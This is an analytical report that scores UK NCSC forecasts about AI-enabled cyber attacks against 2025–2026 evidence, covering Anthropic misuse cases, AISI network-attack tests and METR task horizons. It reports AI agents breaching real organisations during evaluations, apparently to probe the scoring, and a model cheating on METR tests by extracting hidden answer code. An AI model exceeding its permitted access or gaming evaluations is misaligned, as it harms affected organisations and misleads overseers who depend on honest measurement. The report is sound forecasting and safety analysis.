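This account comes from one company, Anthropic, describing the misuse of its own product. It could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, which few outsiders could, but it also had reasons to present the case as historic and under control, so the 80–90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate. The verdicts below depend only on the less precise facts that AI did most of the work and people still made some decisions.

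This case does not contradict the October 2023 judgement on automated hacking, whichever way its date is read. If "by 2025" meant by the end of 2024, the campaign came too late to count against it. If it meant by the end of 2025, the campaign falls within the period, and the judgement holds only because the campaign was not fully automated. A planner who took the judgement to mean that human hackers would still be doing most of the work in 2025 would have been badly wrong.

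The January 2024 judgement that advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025 also seems right. Anthropic believed its case was the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human involvement, and it came more than eight months into 2025. Since NCSC did not define "more advanced uses", an earlier, smaller case might still count as one.

NCSC's view that only well-resourced attackers would make sophisticated use of AI has held up less well. NCSC reasoned partly that attackers would need high-quality data to train their own systems. The group Anthropic caught had state backing, but it used a commercial model rather than one it had trained itself. A few weeks before Anthropic detected that group, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware written by AI. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts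 it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that how well attackers orchestrated the AI, rather than their technical skill, now distinguished high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

NCSC partly foresaw this. It saw a "realistic possibility" that expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread. But a defender who planned around the "highly likely" judgement would have expected sophisticated AI-assisted attacks to come only from a few well-funded groups, and by late 2025 that assumption was becoming unsafe.

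The ransomware case is also relevant to the October 2023 statement about novel malware. It shows that criminals had managed this by August 2025 if "novel" means newly written, but it doesn't show that they had made malware that works in a new way. The statement includes neither a definition of "novel" nor a band, so it cannot be judged right or wrong.

### Real attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The approach Anthropic had seen in the espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. In one theft from a software provider's customers, AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with little supervision) did nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed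 the stolen data.

These cases strongly support NCSC's judgement that a wider range of attackers would get access to AI-enabled tools. They do not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and warned that they were not typical.

They are much harder to use against NCSC's judgement that full automation is "unlikely". Suppose a person names a target, and AI agents then find a way in, move through the network and remove the data. Some people would call this fully automated because the agents do everything after the target is named. Others would say that choosing the victim is the first step of an attack, so a person is still involved. NCSC added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which points to the stricter reading, but it did not say how much involvement counts or at what stage.

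The settling rule suggested earlier requires that no person chose or corrected a step between finding the way in and removing the data. A person can still choose the target, because that comes before those steps, so some of the 2026 cases could come close to meeting this requirement. But the rule also requires NCSC or an allied agency to confirm the intrusion, and a report from Anthropic does not count because Anthropic is a company. In its most detailed espionage case, people also refined the AI's instructions when needed.

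British evidence from late 2026 also describes people working with AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly across several sectors since September. The attackers used tools that let AI models run hacking software, and the NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new ones.

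A cyber attack disrupted some online services at the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The prime minister told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says this was not the finding of a completed forensic investigation. Until investigators establish what the AI did, the case should not count for or against any of the judgements.

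### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results for a 32-step network attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

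In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same 45% success rate in the first simulation would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. The first completion of the second simulation is better evidence of improvement, although it also rests on only ten attempts.

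AISI gave the models network access at the start, so they did not have to break in. There were no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Neither result meets NCSC's wording, because the attacks were not end-to-end and the targets were easy.

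By December AISI had built a harder test network, with stronger security controls and no deliberate route in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over this network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

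This is a much more serious challenge to the 2025 judgement. If "development" of a fully automated attack includes a laboratory demonstration, NCSC's judgement may have proved wrong about a month before it expired, on the strictest reading of its date. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes important limits to AISI's test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection but had no security team, a fault in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and some standard protections were off. The models also only had to gain administrator control of part of the network, whereas a real spy or criminal would still have to steal or disrupt something.

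The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He added that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of how many organisations attackers will break into.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a sceptical argument about this difference. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage. It is a weaker defence of the "unlikely" judgement, which was about whether automated attacks would exist, not whether they would be catastrophic. Attackers also need time to adopt a new model, and NCSC reported its marked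 rise in AI-assisted attacks only that autumn.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 some AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025 to learn what its models can do before releasing them. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

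No spy or criminal was behind these incidents, so they provide little evidence of how attackers behave. But the targets were real, so one of the main objections to simulations doesn't apply. The incidents also weaken the assumption that a person has to choose the victim, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

Whether the incidents count against NCSC's forecast also depends on what "advanced" and "attack" mean. "Advanced" might describe the techniques or how well the target was defended, and "attack" might require intent to harm. NCSC wrote about "threat actors" throughout, so its analysts probably had deliberate attacks in mind. On that reading, the incidents do not settle the forecast. A planner responsible for a hospital network would be right to find this unsatisfying, because an accidental intrusion can do the same damage as a deliberate one. Future rules for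 settling forecasts should state whether accidents count.

### Did the volume of attacks rise?

In January 2024, NCSC judged that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. This looks easy to check because NCSC publishes incident counts. Kaye's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* gives 204 "nationally significant" incidents for the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, so the forecast looks like a clear success.

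However, the figure for the following year was 80, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The drop is odd because Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* quotes NCSC's chief executive describing the number of incidents as "fairly steady" in April 2026, more than halfway through the year the lower figure covers. A change in how NCSC classifies incidents might explain some of the difference. If the counts are comparable, serious incidents fell by 61% while attackers were adopting AI quickly.

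Neither the rise nor the fall shows what AI contributed, because criminals may have become more active for other reasons, victims may have reported more, or defences may have improved. In 2024 NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. This is circular, because it treats the same increase as both the predicted effect of AI and the proof that AI caused it. By the same reasoning, the fall would imply that attackers got less out of AI in the year to August 2026, which is hard to believe given the cases Anthropic found.

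A better measure would be the share of investigated incidents in which attackers used AI for a specified task. NCSC could have recorded that share in January 2024 and again two years later. The qualitative evidence does favour its forecast. Insurance Times reports that NCSC's October 2025 review found attackers had largely used AI to improve existing techniques, as NCSC had expected.

### Ten judgements scored

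None of the ten judgements below came with a rule for deciding whether it proved correct, so the fourth column gives the main question a scorer would have to answer. The outcomes are as of early December 2026.

| Judgement | Assessment | Phrase and band | Settling rule | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development slows to 2025 | Oct 2023 | Unlikely, 25–35% | None; no measure of pace | Did not happen, at least in cyber tasks | AISI |
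| Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Oct 2023 | Unlikely, 25–35% | None; "fully" undefined | Did not happen | Anthropic |
| Open-source models overtake the commercial frontier by 2025 | Oct 2023 | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | None; no agreed measure of capability | Apparently did not happen | General model comparisons |
| More advanced uses of AI in cyber operations before 2025 | Jan 2024 | Unlikely, 25–35% | None; "advanced" undefined | Apparently did not happen | Anthropic |
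| Only well-resourced attackers make sophisticated use of AI | Jan 2024 | Highly likely, 80–90% | None; "sophisticated" undefined | Doubtful by late 2025 | Anthropic |
| AI increases volume and impact of attacks within two years | Jan 2024 | Almost certain, 95 to under 100% | None; indicator has no threshold | Incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown | Kaye |
| Wider range of attackers gains AI-enabled tools | May 2025 | Highly likely, 80–90% | None; no starting count | Happened | Anthropic |
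| Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | May 2025 | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | None; "access" undefined | Has not happened | techUK |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027, if defences lag | May 2025 | Realistic possibility, 40 to under 50% | None; no measure of vulnerability | Open | None that settles it |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | None; "development" and "advanced" undefined | Open; depends on the wording | Anthropic; Help Net Security |

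The judgement on pace was right for cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than its November 2025 estimate. On universal access, techUK's summary of NCSC's 2026 review describes a widening gap between organisations that use AI for defence and those with weak security.

The judgement about open-source models appears to have held, since commercial developers still had the strongest general-purpose models at the end of 2024 and of 2025. There was no agreed way to compare models, however, so a supporter of open models could have claimed they were ahead after a win on one test. Planners needed to know whether open models would be good enough for attackers, who don't need the best model. The forecast gave no warning that open models would help make attacks cheaper. By November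 2026, Martin reports, NCSC was citing "cheap, capable open models" as part of the reason for the fall in cost.

Six of the ten judgements can reasonably be scored: the three from October 2023, the one on advanced uses, and the two from May 2025 on wider access to tools and universal access to defence. Their average Brier score, calculated from the midpoints of their probability bands, is 0.053, which is excellent. But the score is this good mostly because the judgements correctly predicted that something dramatic would not happen, and it leaves out the judgements that were too vague to score, as in the Canadian study.

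The score changes greatly when two of the vague judgements are included. The average over eight judgements is 0.054 if sophisticated use did stay with well-resourced attackers and fully automated attacks do not arrive, and 0.191 if both judgements turn out wrong. NCSC's forecasting could therefore look outstanding or mediocre, depending on how a scorer interprets "sophisticated", "advanced" and "development".

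### Nineteen uses of "almost certain"

The table below counts the yardstick phrases in the May 2025 assessment. The counts help explain why a good score might not mean much. The second column includes headings that repeat a key judgement, while the third leaves out repeated judgements.

| Phrase | All uses | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 19 | 14 |
| Highly likely | 10 | 9 |
| Likely | 3 | 3 |
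| Realistic possibility | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely | 1 | 1 |
| Highly unlikely | 0 | 0 |
| Remote chance | 1 | 1 |

The count leaves out two uses of "likely" in a definition. The repeats are not entirely consistent: a key judgement links the growing importance of "cyber security at scale" to something that will "almost certainly" happen, while the matching heading in the body of the report says this is "likely".

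Excluding repeats, 23 of the 29 judgements are "highly likely" or "almost certain". If all 23 came true and the one "unlikely" judgement, on fully automated attacks, turned out wrong, the average Brier score over those 24 would be 0.029. NCSC could therefore miss the most important development of the period and still score far better than the Canadian analysts, whose score was 0.074.

Many of the "almost certain" statements describe trends that were already under way. NCSC wrote that AI would "continue" to make hacking more effective, that attackers were "already" using it, and that skilled ones would "continue" to experiment with automation. It also wrote that the time between a software flaw being announced and being exploited had already shrunk to days, and that AI would reduce it further. A fifth statement, that connecting AI to more systems gives attackers more to aim at, is in the present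 tense.

Another four judgements were almost certain to prove correct, for example that poor security would increase opportunities for attackers and that organisations would need to keep the security of their AI systems up to date. The remaining five of the 14 could plausibly have turned out false, such as the judgement that companies selling hacking tools would build AI into their products.

There are good reasons to include near-certain judgements in an assessment. An official who does not follow the subject needs to know which trends analysts consider settled, and an assessment containing only surprising claims would be misleading. Some of these judgements also help people make decisions. If attackers will exploit new flaws faster, an organisation that takes three weeks to install security fixes should install them sooner. In December 2026, Haigh advised dealing with vulnerabilities within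 hours rather than days.

Planners mostly lack an estimate of how large the change will be. "Faster" could mean that exploitation takes two days instead of four, or that it takes twenty minutes. The first might call for a few more staff, while the second would require automatic updates or taking some systems offline. NCSC could have kept its high confidence in the direction of change and added a less certain judgement about a threshold, such as a 60% chance that attackers exploit half of serious flaws within 24 hours of disclosure by the end of 2026. Such a forecast could be checked against events, and organisations could use it to work out how quickly they needed to respond.

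### Breakthroughs and surprises

The January 2024 assumption of no breakthrough in transformative AI was a fair caveat in some respects. Analysts cannot work out the consequences of an invention nobody has made. NCSC told readers what a breakthrough might affect, including malware and the discovery of unknown software flaws. It also said the assumption should be kept under review, so planners who read this knew that the judgements were conditional.

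Nobody could tell whether the condition had failed. NCSC's glossary defines transformative AI as "an advanced AI system with transformative impact on society", which is close to circular, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, emerged in late 2024, and AISI measures its faster trend in cyber capability from that point. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 espionage campaign relied on model features that had been absent or much less developed a year earlier. These advances probably did not transform society within the two years, but they did change hacking, which was the subject of the assessment. The forecasts mostly held, but if they had failed badly, NCSC could have argued that a breakthrough had occurred.

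The assumption may also have lowered the probabilities that readers took away. For example, if advanced uses had a 30% chance without a breakthrough and an 80% chance with one, a 10% chance of a breakthrough would make the overall probability 35%, just within the "unlikely" range. A 20% chance would make it 40%, which is a "realistic possibility". NCSC did not publish a probability for a breakthrough, so readers could not make this adjustment.

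The other two documents contain warnings of surprise instead. According to the October 2023 document, unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge. This is honest, but it cannot fail as a forecast, because in a fast-moving field there will always be some threat that was not listed. In May 2025 NCSC warned that technical surprise was "likely", but it is unclear whether its other judgements, such as the 30% or so for fully automated attacks, already allowed for surprise.

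If NCSC's figure allowed for surprise, NCSC must have thought fully automated attacks very unlikely without one. For example, if the chance of a surprise was 65%, the midpoint of "likely", and a surprise would raise the chance of such attacks to 40%, the chance without a surprise would have to be about 11% to give 30% overall. If the figure did not allow for surprise, it applied only to the 35% of futures in which nothing unexpected happened, and planners had no estimate for the rest. A surprise could also lower the chance of such attacks, for instance if progress stalled, but NCSC didn't say which direction it had in mind.

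A surprise warning is much more useful when it includes a warning indicator, which is an observation chosen in advance to trigger a review. In May 2025, NCSC could have said that it would publish a new probability for fully automated attacks when a model completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. That would have triggered a review in April 2026, more than eight months before the earliest date the judgement could expire. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the successor assessment looking ahead to 2028, came out in November 2026.

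## Extrapolating measured AI capability over 24 months

NCSC relied on expert judgement about AI progress when it rated fully automated attacks "unlikely" by 2027. Researchers can also measure the capabilities of successive models and extend the trend. The resulting forecast depends heavily on one estimated number, the doubling time, though it looks more objective than expert judgement because anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

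### How METR and AISI measure a task horizon

Ordinary test scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100% and mean little outside the test. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR proposed measuring models by the length of task they can complete. An AI system's task horizon, which METR calls a "time horizon", is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

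The version in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experienced professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, so one slow person has less effect than in an ordinary average.) If METR has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates one. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

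p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person L hours, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% task horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. Its 80% task horizon, the length at which p is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The two figures can be far apart. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% task horizon is about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives a 33% chance of success on a 40-hour task. A company that needs reliable work would care about the 1.2 hours, while a criminal who can try many times might care more about the 33%.

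Repeated attempts help less than one would expect from that 33%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its 50% task horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A criminal whose job resembles the tasks GPT-5 always failed could retry many times without success.

AISI applies METR's method to cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% task horizon and, to keep results comparable over time, limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). With that limit, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that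 take an expert 16 minutes.

### From task horizons to a doubling time

To find the doubling time, researchers plot the leading models' task horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. On that scale each doubling is the same vertical distance, so the slope gives the number of doublings per month. The future task horizon is then:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the task horizon today, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months.

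AISI's estimate of d for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, the latter based on progress since late 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described the 8-month figure as an upper bound, meaning that progress might already be faster. Leaving out any one model from the February estimate gave values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

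METR's software results are close to this. AISI calculated from them that the 80% task horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's own estimates of the doubling time for the 50% task horizon, from January 2026, depend on the year the trend starts. The doubling time is 196 days for a trend starting in 2019, 131 days for 2023 and 89 days for 2024. If these rates continued for two years, the task horizon would grow by factors of about 13, 48 and 300.

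An analyst has to decide how much history to use when fitting the trend. A longer period includes more models, so the result depends less on any one of them, but it averages over years in which companies built AI differently. A shorter period is better if the change in 2024 was permanent. METR's measurements aren't enough to determine which period is right, and AISI warned that its fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

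### What the doubling time does to a two-year forecast

A task horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 8-fold over 24 months. It grows about 34-fold if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and 64-fold if it is 4 months. If the horizon is one hour today, it would reach 8, about 34 or 64 hours in two years.

A planner more often wants to know when a particular capability will arrive. Suppose the concern is a hacking task that would take an expert 40 hours, about one working week. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes log₂(40) = 5.3 doublings. That is about 43 months at the November 2025 rate, 25 months at the February 2026 rate and 21 months at a 4-month doubling time. The capability arrives within 24 months only if the doubling time is below about 4.5 months. AISI's estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so including or excluding one model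 can change whether the forecast is yes or no.

The extrapolation should therefore produce a probability instead of a date. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of the doubling time is 4.7 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 6.3 months. The last column below shows the resulting chance of reaching each task length within 24 months, assuming a lognormal distribution for the doubling time, a starting point of exactly one hour and steady exponential growth.

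| Task length | Doublings from one hour | Months if d = 8 | Months if d = 4.7 | Months if d = 4 | Chance within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 24 | 14 | 12 | 99% |
| 16 hours | 4.0 | 32 | 19 | 16 | 86% |
| 40 hours | 5.3 | 43 | 25 | 21 | 43% |
| 100 hours | 6.6 | 53 | 31 | 27 | 12% |

On the UK yardstick, the 40-hour task is a "realistic possibility". If the analyst keeps the same proportional spread but centres d on 8 months, the chance falls below 1%, a "remote chance". Centring d on 4 months raises it to 70%, or "likely". A reader who saw only those three phrases might assume that the analysts had found a new threat, when they had only revised d.

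The starting value also matters, though less. METR's error bars have usually been a factor of about two in each direction. Starting from two hours instead of one brings every date forward by one doubling time, and starting from 30 minutes delays it by the same amount. At d = 4.7, the forecast date for the 40-hour task therefore ranges from 20 to 30 months from now, even if the trend is exactly right.

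### Where the measurements run out

A 40-hour task is longer than any task in the suites behind these trends. AISI's longest takes 12 hours. METR had none over 30 hours in March 2026, and its results page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five. AISI had six tasks of that length, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six. When a model passes every task, researchers can't see where its success rate would start to fall, so the fitted curve puts almost no upper limit on the length of task it can complete.

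Critics noticed the shortage of tasks earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that in 2025 METR's data contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, which was the range of the leading models' task horizons. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could improve its result by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

The uncertainty in a single measurement now equals many months of progress. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, an increase that would take about 17 months at a 4.7-month doubling time.

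Some of this uncertainty cancels out in the trend. If METR's human times are all too long by the same proportion, every model's task horizon is too long by that proportion and the doubling time does not change. The trend also covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so small errors have little effect on the slope. But errors that affect only the longest tasks do not cancel, because only the newest models are good enough for those tasks to affect their measured horizons. A METR researcher acknowledged in METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that if METR has misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. This is a serious problem for a planner deciding between a doubling time of seven months and one of four.

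Estimates of task horizons also depend on how the curve is fitted. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50% task horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's task horizon to about 7 hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in the model it uses to estimate horizons, which lowered recent 50% task horizons by up to 20%. The January doubling times above predate that correction. Most of the reasonable alternative assumptions METR tried would lower the newest models' 50% task horizons further, while often raising their 80% horizons.

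METR has since made its tests harder. Its November 2026 update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks will let forecasters track further gains, but they also change what METR is measuring. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although many of the models were the same.

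AISI's harder tests have not lasted long either. AISI spent five months building the hardened simulated network that two OpenAI models took over in late 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI saying it "was solved the first time we used it". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected any model to pass until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. The result is clearly a rapid advance since April, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says, but it does not give a new doubling time because a pass or fail on one network can't be placed on a scale of task lengths.

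### When a model cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change the measured result. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of doing the task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

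| How METR treated cheating | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the choice of how to score the test makes a difference equal to 21 months of progress, nearly the whole of a two-year forecast horizon.

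METR's standard rule is sensible for most purposes, because an employer would not want a program that cheats. It is less clearly right for security forecasting, because finding an unintended way around a restriction is a large part of hacking. Some of what METR marks as failure may therefore be evidence of the skill that worries NCSC. But exploiting a weakness in METR's test software is little evidence of how well the model would do against a bank. An analyst who uses these numbers should report at least the first two rows, rather than choosing whichever supports the conclusion.

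AISI's token limit has a similar effect. Without the limit, success rates on AISI's cyber tasks are too high to calculate a task horizon, but estimates made under it understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit, and thought performance would probably still improve with more.

### From test tasks to real work and real harm

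A task in these suites is more like a job for a new contractor than the work of an experienced employee. It comes with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. METR's researchers have found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that task horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks inside OpenAI. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% task horizon of two or three hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February.

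In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that extrapolations of METR's results greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is persuasive about the level of capability. His claim that growth has also been much slower is less convincing, because it is based on only four months of OpenAI's 80% task horizon, from June to October, and OpenAI's other figures show faster growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those success rates, which were below 80%, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Neither comparison is very strong, because the mix of tasks that staff gave the agents may have changed.

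If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor, a planner can still use the trend. For example, a real-world task horizon one-sixth as long as METR's would be 2.6 doublings behind, so at a 4.7-month doubling time it would follow the same path about 12 months later. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. METR's November results give his view some support, at least for work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

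Predicting harm from AI's performance on real work requires further assumptions. An attacker needs access to the model, a way round its safeguards, a sufficiently weak target and a reason to attack it. AISI stated that its trend does not show how these capabilities would translate against defended, real-world systems. These four conditions need not change in proportion to the task horizon, so multiplying last year's losses from cyber attacks by 34 would be a mistake even with a better estimate of d.

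The danger can also be greater than test results suggest. Attackers can choose the targets and tasks that suit AI best, keep the few successes from many attempts, and get a person to finish what the model could not. A capability can therefore be useful to them well before a model reaches a 50% success rate on the whole task.

### AI 2027 and a forecast that missed the other way

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build systems far more capable than people. One of the models behind it assumes superexponential growth, where each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the one before. This growth curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time would give a straight line.

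The authors later graded the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they compared the actual change with the change predicted by that point, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. They first estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised the estimate to closer to 75%.

Readers had been making rougher checks of their own. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion of GPT-5's results, one commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a software-repair test, had risen from about 64% to 75% since *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had predicted 85% by the end of August, so the score had risen 11 of the predicted 21 percentage points, or 52% of the predicted pace. Another reader read an 80% task horizon of four hours at the end of 2025 off the scenario's superexponential curve. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August, and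 Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over one hour the following February.

A pace score, which compares actual progress with forecast progress, depends on the scale used. Suppose a forecast has the task horizon growing from one hour to eight, but it reaches only four. Progress was two-thirds of the forecast if measured in doublings (two of three), but 43% if measured in hours (three of seven). Doublings are the better choice for a measure that grows exponentially, but a test score capped at 100% has no equally natural scale, so an overall pace score across many measures is only a rough summary.

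A score of 65% overstates how close a forecast was. At 65% of the predicted pace, 24 months of predicted progress take 37 months, and at 75% they take 32. If the forecast was a 4-month doubling time, 65% of the pace means doubling every 6.2 months. The task horizon then grows about 15-fold in two years instead of 64-fold, so the forecast was too high by a factor of more than four.

The grade does not measure calibration, because *AI 2027* did not give a probability for each prediction. Still, *AI 2027* included enough dated numbers that it could be found wrong, which is unusually good practice for a scenario.

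The superexponential assumption may still be right. In a January 2026 note, METR concedes that there is a good argument for it, since an AI able to do everything people can would have no upper limit on its task horizon. But there is very little data on how sharply the curve bends. In the AI Futures Project's later forecasting model, changing that parameter alone moves the forecast arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

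*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but a more cautious extrapolation soon proved too slow. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% task horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

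Cotra's forecast had a named measure, a date and a range, but was still difficult to settle because METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applied to her median and nearly everything above it. A longer set of tasks could give a figure for the end of 2026, but it would come from a different test than the one she was forecasting. Anyone who writes a rule for settling a forecast with a benchmark should therefore specify what happens if models reach the benchmark's limit before the forecast date.

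### The April 2026 letter

UK ministers acted on a change in the measured trend before the next scheduled threat assessment. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and AISI found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. On 15 April, about a week later, the technology secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AI cyber capabilities were accelerating faster than expected, and told companies to plan for a rapid increase over the next year.

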